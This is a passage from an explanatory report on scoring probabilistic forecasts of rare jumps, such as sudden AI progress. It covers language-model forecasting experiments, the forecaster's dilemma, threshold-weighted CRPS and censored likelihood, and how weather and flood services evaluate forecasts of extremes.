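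Stating what the numbers represented sometimes helped. Naming the country and start date raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. A single sentence saying that the data came from a communicable disease raised the 20-week measles correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the hyperinflations made no difference, although models asked directly about those economies identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that Brazil's inflation might stabilise after a currency reform, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high. People who forecast AI progress know what they are forecasting, so the results for unlabelled numbers probably overstate the problem for them.

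### Why the Brier score and the CRPS disagreed

Merrill and colleagues also turned the five-quantile forecasts for the four collapsible quantities into yes-or-no forecasts by asking whether each outcome would exceed the median across all the games. The same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS, so the disagreement did not arise because the yes-or-no questions were easier.

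The difference came from the upper tail. As the horizon grew, the correlation for the 90th percentile alone fell from +0.78 to −0.57, while the correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. The capable models had raised their upper percentiles to follow the growth, which, oddly, made those percentiles better calibrated. In the strategy game, only 61% of outcomes fell below the average model's 90th percentile, and the capable models came closer to the correct 90%.

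Better-calibrated percentiles can still lose more because calibration measures only how often a forecast misses, while the CRPS also depends on how far it misses. A forecaster loses a tenth of a point for every unit by which their 90th percentile turns out too high, and nine tenths for every unit by which it turns out too low. A forecaster who is too low by 100 on nine questions loses 810 points in total, while one who is right on those nine but too high by 10,000 on a tenth question loses 1,000.

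Merrill and colleagues attribute the capable models' losses to small penalties for raised upper tails on the many routine cases. In the measles data, rare, enormous errors seem to have mattered more. Sixteen weeks ahead, 79% of outcomes were above the average model's 90th percentile, so overshooting was the exception. But several models had average losses above 100,000 cases, while the best averaged about 400. The capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. The reversal under the CRPS therefore most likely came from thresholds far above almost all outcomes.

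### How much depends on raw units

The table shows the effect for two forecasts of a task length that turns out to be 20 hours. One forecaster gives 20 hours a 90% chance and a much larger number a 10% chance, while the other is certain of 20 hours.

| Jump the forecaster allowed for | Extra Brier loss on "more than 100 hours?" | Extra log loss | Extra CRPS in hours | Extra CRPS in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
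| 200 hours | 0.01 | 0.105 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.01 | 0.105 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 hours | 0.01 | 0.105 | 200 | 0.10 |

When the CRPS is measured in hours, the penalty for allowing for a jump that doesn't happen is proportional to the size of the jump. In the last row, that penalty is ten times the loss of a third forecaster who was certain of 40 hours and was wrong by a full doubling. When the CRPS is measured in doublings, the third forecaster's loss is ten times that of the forecaster who allowed for the jump.

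Results as extreme as those in the study therefore probably depend on the units. Merrill and colleagues rescaled the CRPS in some tests, for example by dividing by the typical size of each quantity, and the reversal remained. But dividing by a constant doesn't shrink a huge overshoot relative to a small one on the same kind of question. In the appendices, they never compute the CRPS on the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes. In one test, they take logarithms of the finished CRPS values instead.

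That test comes from an experiment with four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with either 70 or 405 billion parameters and with or without the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In forecasts of artificial epidemics 210 days ahead, the extra training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The median loss rose by a factor of only 1.2 for the smaller model, but by a factor of 34 for the larger one. An error that common and that large would probably still show up if measured in doublings, so a log scale might weaken the reversal without removing it.

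The Llama experiment also helps with the worry that five quantiles distort the results, because its models continued each series ten times and the researchers scored those continuations directly. But the experiment covers only four models, so it can't confirm the correlation across the full set. Five quantiles are a particular problem for jump forecasts, because a jump with a probability below 10% lies entirely beyond the highest quantile.

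Merrill and colleagues recommend using either the CRPS or the log score to catch failures that a single Brier threshold misses. The log score would not reliably catch this one, because it is local and does not depend on how far the remaining probability was from the outcome. This helps someone who gave a justified 10% to a very large jump, but a forecaster who put that 10% on an absurdly high number would score no worse.

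### When growth continues

Growth eventually stopped in every artificial epidemic, so a forecaster who expected it to continue could only lose. Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that never stops. They expected no reversal in that case and thought the test would add little. For AI progress, it is the most important missing case, because it would show whether forecasters who allow for very high outcomes make up for their losses when those outcomes occur.

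The arithmetic suggests they would. In every row of the task-length table, the break-even frequency under the CRPS is the usual 5%, half the probability given to the jump. The results at short horizons, before most of the growth had ended, also suggest this, because the capable models did better there in both the strategy game and the measles data.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a November follow-up with the same short title as the earlier paper. They replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same starting point so that they could compare forecasts with the range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Most quantities in their strategy games grew strongly after turn 60. Among the 24 models, the more capable ones now tended to have a better CRPS, with a correlation of +0.59 and the same sign at every horizon. In simulated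 epidemics the correlation was +0.75, or +0.67 when the question included a vaccination campaign.

Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which change removed the reversal. The follow-up tested newer models and stopped at turn 210. Its numerical questions left out the treasury, which had shown the strongest reversal. Its epidemic reports described the disease and covered a population of 5,000, which leaves far less room for a runaway forecast than a series of unlabelled numbers does. The forecasts were still poor in the strategy game, where every model did worse than a simple baseline that added the average change seen in other games.

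The typical error in the follow-up was also in the opposite direction. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile of calibrated forecasts 25% of the time. They did so 56% of the time in the strategy game, 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in the historical measles data, 20 weeks ahead. Most forecasts of the upper range were too low, even in the measles data, where the capable models had lost heavily under the CRPS.

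Runaway errors of this kind can't happen on AI benchmarks with a maximum score of 100, where the Jump forecast never loses more than about one point to Trend. The risk is greater for quantities without a ceiling, such as task length. In a contest scored with the CRPS in raw units, a forecaster who extrapolated exponential growth too far on one question could lose more than they had gained on dozens of others where they were right to expect more than their competitors did.

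## How can a score concentrate on jumps without rewarding those who always predict them?

The standard CRPS mixes errors about jumps with errors about ordinary progress, so it can't show on its own who foresaw jumps. Scoring only the questions on which a jump occurred doesn't solve this, because a forecaster who will be judged only on extreme outcomes does best by always predicting extremes. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

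Suppose a third forecaster, Always-jump, always spreads all their probability evenly from 40 to 100. If the outcome is 50, their CRPS is 11.7, compared with 28.0 for Jump and 34.2 for Trend, and their log loss is also the lowest of the three. But if jumps happen 10% of the time, their average CRPS over all questions is 43, compared with 7.5 for Jump and 8.0 for Trend.

### Why the best forecaster looks bad on extreme outcomes

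Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with the predictable part accounting for a third of the variance. Overall, the outcomes followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome and the variance of the noise. The unconditional forecaster knew only the overall bell curve. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

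| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% | Log loss, all outcomes | Log loss, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall. It is the best on the top 5% because extreme outcomes are partly luck. When the outcome was 2, the predictable part was only 0.67 on average, so the perfect forecaster's forecasts were centred 1.33 too low on average and the extremist's 1.17 too high. Nobody could have foreseen the rest of the outcome, so the perfect forecaster's shortfall is not a mistake.

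The reversal disappears when most of the variation is predictable, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extremes. Jumps in AI are presumably much closer to the unpredictable case.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters and volatility could change over time had a better CRPS for the current quarter than a simpler one with constant volatility (0.292 against 0.330). In roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model was slightly ahead on CRPS (0.654 against 0.659) and well ahead on the log score. Selecting the quarters with the highest inflation also produced an absurd result, with all four models appearing to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

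People tend to make the same error when judging experts. Lerch and colleagues cite a study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*. The economists who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall, and Denrell and Fang concluded that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone praised for foreseeing an AI surprise may have predicted many others that did not happen.

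### The false report that weighting invites

Scoring only the jumps is an extreme case of multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome. Any such weighting makes a proper score improper, unless the weight is the same for every outcome. To see why, let g be the density a forecaster believes in, S(F, y) the loss of forecast F at outcome y, and w(y) the weight. The expected weighted loss is

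∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy = c × ∫ g*(y) S(F, y) dy

where c = ∫ w(y) g(y) dy and g*(y) = w(y) g(y)/c. The integral on the right is the ordinary expected loss of someone who believes g*. Because S is proper, the best report is g*, not g.

If only outcomes of 40 or more count, g* is the forecaster's belief about how large a jump would be if one happened. Someone who believes the Jump forecast should therefore report the Always-jump forecast, and so should someone who gives a jump a 1% chance but expects it to land in the same range. Their reports then don't show how likely they think a jump is.

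Forecasters have less reason to exaggerate the chance of a jump when the score gives jumps less extra weight. If jumps count five times as much as other outcomes, a forecaster who thinks a jump has a 10% chance does best by reporting 36%, and one who thinks it has a 1% chance does best by reporting 5%.

Economists have used a log score weighted in this way. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, trace it to a 2007 paper by Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini and note that later work showed that it is improper. Lerch and colleagues point out that a forecast with a higher density than another everywhere above the threshold wins under this score, whatever the truth is.

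Selecting questions by the forecast instead of the outcome is safe. An analyst can take all the questions on which someone gave a jump at least a 10% chance and check how often jumps followed.

### Three proper scores for high outcomes

Lerch and colleagues describe three scores that concentrate on chosen outcomes and remain proper. In each formula, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and P = ∫ w(x) f(x) dx. If w is 1 for outcomes of 40 or more and 0 otherwise, P is the forecast probability of a jump.

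Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Conditional likelihood = −w(y) ln(f(y)/P)

Censored likelihood = −w(y) ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − P)

The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up Brier scores as the ordinary CRPS does, but only at the chosen thresholds. When a jump happens, the conditional likelihood is the log score for the jump's size, using the forecast conditional on a jump. It is zero otherwise. The censored likelihood is the ordinary log score when a jump happens. When none does, it is the log score for the statement "no jump", wherever below 40 the outcome fell.

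The table applies them to four forecasts, putting all the weight on values of 40 and above. One is the Trend forecast with 1% of its probability moved to the range from 40 to 100.

| Forecast | Weighted CRPS at 13 | Weighted CRPS at 50 | Censored at 13 | Censored at 50 | Conditional at 13 | Conditional at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 29.9 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Trend with 1% hump | 0.002 | 9.82 | 0.010 | 8.70 | 0 | 4.09 |
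| Jump | 0.20 | 8.37 | 0.105 | 6.40 | 0 | 4.09 |
| Always-jump | 20 | 11.7 | infinite | 4.09 | 0 | 4.09 |

The weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood both penalize the Always-jump forecast heavily when no jump comes, which removes the advantage of always predicting jumps. The same correction worked in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With all the weight on the top 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's weighted CRPS was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575. The weighted CRPS also put the more flexible growth model ahead again for the weakest quarters, by 0.052 to 0.062.

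The conditional likelihood removes the advantage of always predicting jumps but doesn't penalize it. It gives the same loss to forecasters who put 1%, 10% or 100% on a jump, provided they agree about its likely size.

Holzmann and Klar fix this by adding a proper score for whether the outcome falls in the chosen region. If the added score is the log score, the sum equals the censored likelihood. For the Jump forecast at 50, adding −ln 0.1 = 2.30 to the conditional likelihood of 4.09 gives the 6.40 in the table, allowing for rounding.

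### The weighted CRPS keeps the 5% break-even

Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) show in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* that the weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS after every value below the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, is raised to the threshold. With a threshold of 40, an outcome of 13 becomes 40, and the Jump forecast becomes a 90% chance of exactly 40 and a 10% chance of a value between 40 and 100. A draw from that forecast is on average 3 points from 40, and two draws are on average 5.6 points apart. The loss is 3 − 5.6/2 = 0.20, as in the table.

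When there is no jump, Jump's loss is 0.20 higher than Trend's. When there is a jump, equally likely to land anywhere between 40 and 100, Jump's loss is on average 3.8 lower (26.2 against 30). One jump therefore offsets the extra losses on 19 questions without one. The two forecasters break even when jumps occur on 0.20/(0.20 + 3.8) = 5% of questions, the same frequency as under the ordinary CRPS, so the weighting gives no extra advantage to a forecaster who puts probability on jumps.

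This follows from the earlier proof, because weighting changes only D, the squared distance between the Trend forecast and the hump, and D cancels. The break-even frequency is therefore half the probability in the hump for any weights that count some thresholds where the two differ.

Weighting makes the size of the jump matter more. If every jump landed on 50, the break-even frequency would be 10.9% under the weighted CRPS, compared with 6.6% under the ordinary CRPS. If every jump landed on 100, it would be 3.3% instead of 4.1%. The ordinary CRPS gives credit for a jump of any size at thresholds between the main hump and 40, and the weighted version leaves those thresholds out.

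The main benefit of weighting the score is that errors about ordinary progress no longer count. Under the ordinary CRPS, Jump beats Trend when the pace of progress doubles, even without jumps. With all the weight above 40, Jump loses to Trend by 0.20 on practically every such question. A good weighted score is therefore much better evidence that a forecaster foresaw jumps than a good ordinary score is.

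The censored likelihood changes even less in this example. Under the ordinary log score, Jump's extra loss is already 0.105 for every outcome below 40. Censoring leaves both that loss and the gap when a jump comes unchanged, so all the log score's break-even frequencies still hold, including the 4.0% when Trend keeps 1% of its probability between 40 and 100.

### Weighting rarely finds the better forecaster sooner

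To see whether a score that ignores irrelevant errors needs fewer questions, suppose Jump is right and its competitor is Trend with a 1% hump. The table shows roughly how many independent questions it takes for the expected gap in average loss to reach two standard errors.

| Outcomes counted | CRPS | Log score or censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| All | 190 | 100 |
| Above 30 | 200 | 100 |
| Above 40 | 220 | 100 |
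| Above 60 | 340 | 150 |
| Above 80 | 690 | 310 |

Weighting never reduces the number of outcomes needed to tell these two forecasters apart. They agree about the shape of the distribution's main hump, so ordinary outcomes add little noise to the gap between their losses. Raising the threshold mostly discards information, because fewer jumps pass it. The conditional likelihood would never tell the forecasters apart, because they expect jumps of the same size.

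This fits the Neyman–Pearson lemma, according to which no test beats the total log score when one of the two forecasts is exactly right. Lerch and colleagues used the lemma to reinterpret an earlier simulation by Cees Diks and colleagues that seemed to favour weighted scores. As the threshold became more extreme, weighted scores more often detected the difference between the correct forecast, a normal distribution, and a fatter-tailed one. Diks and colleagues had increased the sample size with each more extreme threshold, to keep the expected number of outcomes beyond it at five. With the same larger samples, the unweighted log score did at least as well as the weighted scores, and much better in one-sided tests at extreme thresholds.

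Lerch and colleagues then designed a simulation more favorable to weighted scores. It compared two imperfect forecasts that differed only above zero, using 100 outcomes per test. When the outcomes came from a normal distribution, one forecast had a fat upper tail and the other was an equal mixture of that forecast and the normal distribution. The mixture was better, and the weighted CRPS and censored likelihood identified it more often as the threshold rose.

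They then drew the outcomes from the fat-tailed distribution and compared the mixture with the normal. The mixture was again better, but as the threshold rose, the weighted scores now identified it less and less often, and the weighted CRPS and censored likelihood increasingly favored the normal instead.

The reason is that a high threshold r may leave no outcomes above it. The censored likelihood is then −ln F(r) on every question, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, and the weighted CRPS is the integral of (1 − F(x))² above r. Both scores are lower, and therefore better, for forecasts with less probability above r, whatever the true distribution is. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this also explains the success in the first version, where the better forecast happened to have the thinner tail.

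If the true chance of an AI jump is 10% on each question, a set of 20 independent questions has a 12% chance of containing no jumps. Trend then has the better weighted CRPS by 0.20 on every question. A standard test divides the average gap by its estimated standard error, which is zero when all the gaps are equal, so Trend would appear to win with certainty. The ordinary log score has the same weakness in this example because its gap is also constant. Organisers should therefore report how many jumps a set of questions contained and ignore significance tests when there were few or none.

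### When weighting does help

Holzmann and Klar think these simulations miss the purpose of weighting. Someone who cares only about high outcomes wants to ignore mistakes elsewhere, even large ones. The benefit of weighting doesn't appear if the competing forecasts are equally good outside the region of interest, as they were in the simulation that Lerch and colleagues designed.

Suppose the Jump forecast in the running example is right. One forecaster has the correct 10% hump but centres the main curve on 19 instead of 13, because they expected the pace of progress to double. Another has the correct main curve but puts only 1% in the hump. The table shows how much each mistake adds to the expected loss.

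| Score | Main curve 6 points too high | Only 1% in the hump |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.55 | 0.36 |
| Log score | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| CRPS, thresholds above 40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Censored likelihood, above 40 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The forecaster who was nearly right about ordinary years and gave jumps a tenth of the correct probability does better on both ordinary scores, but the one who was right about jumps does better on both weighted scores. More questions would only make the ranking on the ordinary scores more certain. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things, and an organiser can publish both.

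Holzmann and Klar ran a similar test with two mirror-image forecasts of outcomes drawn from a normal distribution. One forecast had a left tail that was too fat, and the other had a right tail that was too fat. Their unweighted scores were equal on average, as they should be. Scores with weight only on the right favored the forecast with the correct right tail. At very high thresholds, the conditional likelihood could no longer distinguish the forecasts, because too few of the 100 outcomes lay above the threshold.

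They also found a case in real data, the daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 2009 to 2016. A model with fat-tailed shocks forecast returns significantly better than one with normal shocks on the log score over all days. When they put all the weight on large gains, which made up 14% of days, the normal model did better on all four weighted scores they applied, though its advantage was negligible under the weighted CRPS and clear under the conditional likelihood. The fat-tailed model's tail fitted losses better than gains, which was not visible in its good overall score.

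### The best test when only the tail matters

If only high outcomes matter, the competing hypotheses in the Neyman–Pearson argument must change to specify the distribution above the threshold but leave its shape below the threshold open. Holzmann and Klar prove that the censored likelihood then gives the most powerful test among those based on scores that ignore the shape below the threshold.

de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend the result to all tests and to forecasts made one after another, with regions of interest that can change over time. They also prove that the conditional likelihood lacks this property, because it discards the probability of landing in the region. The guarantee requires one of the two forecasts to be exactly right within the region, which real forecasts rarely are.

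The same paper shows how to adapt any strictly proper score. The analyst replaces every outcome outside the region with a single label, such as "no jump", gives that label all the probability the forecast put outside the region, and applies the original score. With the log score, this produces the censored likelihood. With the CRPS, if the region is everything above a single high threshold, placing the label at the threshold produces the weighted CRPS.

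de Punder and colleagues tested the approach on share returns, US inflation and Dutch temperatures. For each, they took six forecasting methods and used a standard procedure to eliminate those that were demonstrably worse than the others. Scores based on conditional distributions left 1.8 times as many methods standing as censored scores did, on average. Adding a yes-or-no score, as Holzmann and Klar recommend, cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 1.3. A shorter list is an improvement only if it still contains the best method, which real data can't confirm, but censored scores also performed well in simulations where the truth was known.

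### Choosing the threshold

The threshold needs to be high enough to keep errors about ordinary progress out of the score, but low enough to leave enough jumps to compare. In the running example, any threshold from about 30 to 40 works well because it lies above almost all of the main hump and excludes no jumps. Real forecasters will disagree about where jumps begin, so the organiser might choose a level that ordinary progress would very rarely reach, even at twice the old pace.

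The organiser has to fix the threshold before the outcome is known. It can differ between questions, as de Punder and colleagues allow, if it depends only on information available when the forecasts are made, but it must not depend on the forecast being scored. They give the example of a censored log score that focuses on the central part of each forecaster's own distribution, which means a forecast that is too narrow can beat the true distribution. Setting the threshold at each forecaster's own 95th percentile would carry a similar risk, since forecasters could influence which outcomes counted.

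Under a hard threshold, forecasts with the same distribution above the threshold get the same score, however bad one of them is below it. Lerch and colleagues suggest a smooth weight instead, such as the cumulative distribution of a bell curve. If the curve has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the weight is 0.003 at 13, 0.16 at 30, 0.5 at 40 and 0.84 at 50. Ordinary outcomes then count a little, and there is no exact boundary to justify. In their simulation, the perfect and unconditional forecasters scored almost the same under the hard threshold, at 0.018 and 0.019. A smooth weight separated them more clearly, at 0.053 and 0.062.

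### Other ways to weight the CRPS

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares the threshold-weighted CRPS with an outcome-weighted version proposed by Holzmann and Klar. The outcome-weighted version applies only when the outcome is above the threshold, and it computes the CRPS of the forecast's distribution above that threshold. Like the conditional likelihood, it measures how well someone predicted the size of a jump and ignores how likely they thought a jump was.

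Adding a Brier score for whether a jump happens fixes that, but the combined score still differs from the threshold-weighted CRPS when no jump comes. The combined score then gives the same loss to all forecasts with a 10% chance of a jump. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives a loss of 0.20 if the 10% is spread from 40 to 100, but only 0.07 if it is spread from 40 to 60, so it penalizes a false alarm about a huge jump more than one about a modest jump. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. For quantities without a ceiling, it also brings back the heavy penalties for very high forecasts, though a log scale would reduce them.

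Allen, Bhend and colleagues recommend the threshold-weighted version for extreme weather, partly because the outcome-weighted score is undefined if none of a forecast's simulated outcomes passes the threshold. Weather forecasts often consist of only a few dozen such outcomes. An AI model that answers a question with a small sample of possible values would have the same problem. Meteorologists already use threshold weighting to compare AI weather models with physical ones, as in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026).

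Many people forecast a single number instead of a distribution. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to avoid the dilemma for such forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one. For someone who reports their median, the method agrees with the weighted CRPS. With a threshold of 40, the method raises any forecast or outcome below 40 to 40, and the loss is the distance between the two. The loss is therefore 10 points both for forecasting 13 when the outcome is 50 and for forecasting 50 when the outcome is 13.

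### Jumps in several quantities at once

A surprise in AI might consist of moderate gains on many benchmarks at once, none of them remarkable alone. Meteorologists have a similar problem with floods, which can follow several days of moderately heavy rain. The work by Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel extends threshold weighting to such cases by using the fact that the CRPS is a kernel score, built entirely from distances. Let ρ be a suitable measure of distance, which may cover several quantities together, and let v be a rule that moves outcomes before anyone measures the distance between them. The loss is

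(average of ρ(v(X), v(y))) − ½ (average of ρ(v(X), v(X′)))

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. With ordinary distance and a rule that moves everything below 40 up to 40, this is the weighted CRPS again.

To focus on a joint surprise, an organiser could define the region of interest as all results in which a mathematics score and a programming score both exceed chosen levels. The rule v would leave those results unchanged and move every other result to one fixed point. Forecasts that differ only outside the region would then get identical scores. If the original scoring rule is strictly proper, forecasts that differ inside the region would still get different expected scores, and the true forecast would have the best expected score.

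The organiser must choose both the region and the distance. If one benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and another quantity runs into thousands of hours, the second will dominate a straight-line distance unless the organiser rescales it. But the break-even frequency is still half the probability given to the joint surprise, as for every kernel score.

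## How do weather and flood services judge forecasts of rare extremes?

Weather and flood services forecast the same quantities every day at thousands of places, so they have far more practice than anyone in AI at judging forecasts of rare events. They usually set the threshold for an extreme event in advance, score every forecast (including those for quiet days), and compare the scores with those of a simple reference forecast. They report results for several thresholds, with a margin of error for each.

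### Choosing the thresholds

An amount of rain that is normal in one place can cause a flood in another, so services usually set a separate threshold for each location. In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) set thresholds at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall for each US weather station they studied. They took the percentiles from a reconstruction of the weather between 1990 and 2020 because some stations lacked long records.

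Flood forecasters use return periods. A river has a 1% chance of exceeding its 100-year level in any given year. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), part of the European Union's Copernicus programme, provides these levels for every cell of its map. Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hapi* that GloFAS takes the highest simulated flow in each year from 1979 to 2022 and fits a Gumbel distribution to these 44 values. There is a 64% chance that 44 years contain no 100-year flood, so the estimated level depends heavily on the shape of the fitted tail. A Gumbel tail is fairly thin, so a river whose floods have a fat tail will probably exceed its estimated 100-year level more than once a century on average.

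Services can also set thresholds according to consequences. Allen, Bhend and colleagues used thresholds from Switzerland's heat warnings, whose levels are based on research into how high temperatures affect health.

### A test on extreme rain

Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US model that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. They scored rainfall forecasts up to 48 hours ahead from 973 daily runs of each model between January 2022 and August 2024. They started in 2022 because GraphCast's developers had used data up to 2021. They scored every forecast, wet or dry, with a threshold-weighted CRPS that counted only thresholds above each station's 99th percentile.

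HRRR's 3 km grid puts it at a disadvantage against GraphCast, whose cells are about 21 by 27 km. If the finer model predicts a storm of the right size a few kilometres from where it occurs, it is penalised twice, for a false alarm in one place and a miss in the other. A model that predicts no storm is penalised only for the miss. To reduce this double penalty, Loveday and Hertneky also treated each model's values from the area around a station as a distribution of possible rainfall at the station.

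| Comparison | Ordinary CRPS | CRPS above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Single grid points | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| Areas of similar size | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better only at short lead times |

The ordinary CRPS mostly reflected light and moderate rain, which is much more common. With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead, and only with the larger of two areas.

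One storm can affect dozens of stations, so treating each station as a separate test would make the results look too certain. Loveday and Hertneky averaged the scores across stations first, then calculated 99% confidence intervals that allowed for correlation over time.

They also cite an earlier comparison of meteorologists' temperature forecasts with automated ones. The two did about equally well on ordinary squared error, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at predicting extremes.

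### What better tail forecasts can cost

Forecasters ranked by a weighted score may concentrate on the tail and neglect ordinary outcomes. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in statistical models that correct the UK Met Office's wind forecasts (*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*). For each of 124 UK stations, the models turn 18 simulations into a single distribution of wind speed two days ahead. The researchers fitted the models to 21 months of data and tested them on the next 15 months.

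They first tried an improper method, which gave more weight to cases where the observed wind was strong. On the strongest winds in the test period, the resulting model's CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained in the ordinary way. But its Brier score for whether strong winds would occur was 18% worse, because it predicted them far too often.

Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS avoided this problem. With the threshold at each station's 90th percentile, the weighted score improved by about 1.3% on average, but the ordinary CRPS became 3.6% worse for one type of distribution and 2.9% worse for another. Wessel and colleagues then trained the models on the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the weighted one. For the first type of distribution, this kept nearly all of the improvement in the weighted score, and the ordinary CRPS was 1.6% worse instead of 3.6%.

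This trade-off arises because a curve with few adjustable parameters can't fit both ordinary and extreme winds well. A forecaster who can report any distribution doesn't face it, since both rules are proper. Someone who has to describe AI progress with a single bell curve would face the same trade-off, which is another reason for contests to let people add a second hump.

The gains also required plenty of data. Training on the weighted score brought little benefit at individual stations, and the 90th-percentile threshold needed data from more stations than the 80th-percentile threshold.

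### When forecasters give a single number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as expected rainfall. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Robert Taggart of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology splits ordinary scores for such forecasts into parts that each cover a different range of outcomes. Honest forecasts have the best expected score on each part.

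Taggart illustrates this with 10,000 simulated cases and two forecasting systems. System A is more accurate at low values and system B at high values.

| Squared error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part for values below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part for values of 10 or more | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The overall difference is not statistically significant, but the differences in both parts are large and clear.

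Taggart also shows why organisers shouldn't just select the cases that look extreme. Suppose a service compares two systems only when system A forecasts at least 20 mm of rain. A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. An analyst can still use a forecaster's past predictions to choose cases for a calibration check, but announcing such a rule before a contest gives forecasters a reason to change their predictions. If an AI contest counted only questions on which someone gave a jump at least a 10% chance, people could avoid being scored by reporting 9%.

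The ranking can also depend on which number forecasters have to report. Taggart compared two systems' real forecasts of daily rain in Sydney over two years, giving full weight to levels above 42.2 mm, which Sydney exceeds about six times a year. One system forecast the 90th percentile better than the other one and two days ahead, but forecast the 25th percentile worse one day ahead.

For AI jumps, it matters which number forecasters are asked to report. If only values above 40 count, Taggart's score rates the means of the Trend and Jump forecasts, 13 and 18.7, the same whatever the outcome, because both are below 40. An organiser would learn more by asking for the 95th percentile, which is 21 for Trend and 70 for Jump. Under the percentile version of the score, which also counts only values above 40, Jump loses 1.5 points more than Trend when no jump comes and 21 points less, on average,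 when one does. Jump therefore scores better overall if jumps happen more than about 7% of the time.

### Counting floods, misses and false alarms

Flood services issue warnings as well as probabilities, so they also count the floods they warned about, the floods they missed and the false warnings. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) used to send too few alerts to measure its success rate precisely. *Quality control, validation and user feedback of the European Flood Alert System* (2011) reports 20 to 30 alerts a year, more than half of them correct. With 25 alerts and a true success rate of one half, chance alone could move the observed rate by 20 percentage points in either direction.

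Pooling many rivers produces far more cases. In *A skill assessment of the European Flood Awareness System notifications*, Casado Rodríguez, Carton De Wiart and colleagues (2023) identified 1,327 floods, defined as flows above a station's five-year level, at more than 2,300 stations in two years. They wanted to improve the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) rule for sending notifications, which at the time required, among other things, a forecast probability of at least 30% in three consecutive forecasts. By 2024, EFAS required a probability of at least 50%, at least two days ahead, for rivers draining 1,000 km² or more. Casado Rodríguez writes in *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications* that these formal notifications are more likely to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm.

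A common summary of the counts is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better:

F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (all warnings + all floods)

Zhang and colleagues used it to compare their AI model, Hapi, with GloFAS and with a forecast of no change. The table shows the results for three-day-ahead forecasts of river flow in the United States in 2024.

| Flood level | Hapi | GloFAS | No change |
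|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 5-year | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 20-year | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 100-year | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The F1 score tends to fall as events become rarer, even if forecasters are equally good at telling floods from non-floods. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that doesn't depend on how common floods are. On this measure, Hapi's score fell from 0.93 for 1.5-year floods to 0.72 for 100-year floods, so it was worse at predicting the rarer ones.

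Hapi's lead over GloFAS is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave Hapi weather data reconstructed after the fact, while GloFAS used weather forecasts. They also scored all the models against simulated river flow. Against real gauges, Hapi's typical accuracy was much lower, though still better than GloFAS's.

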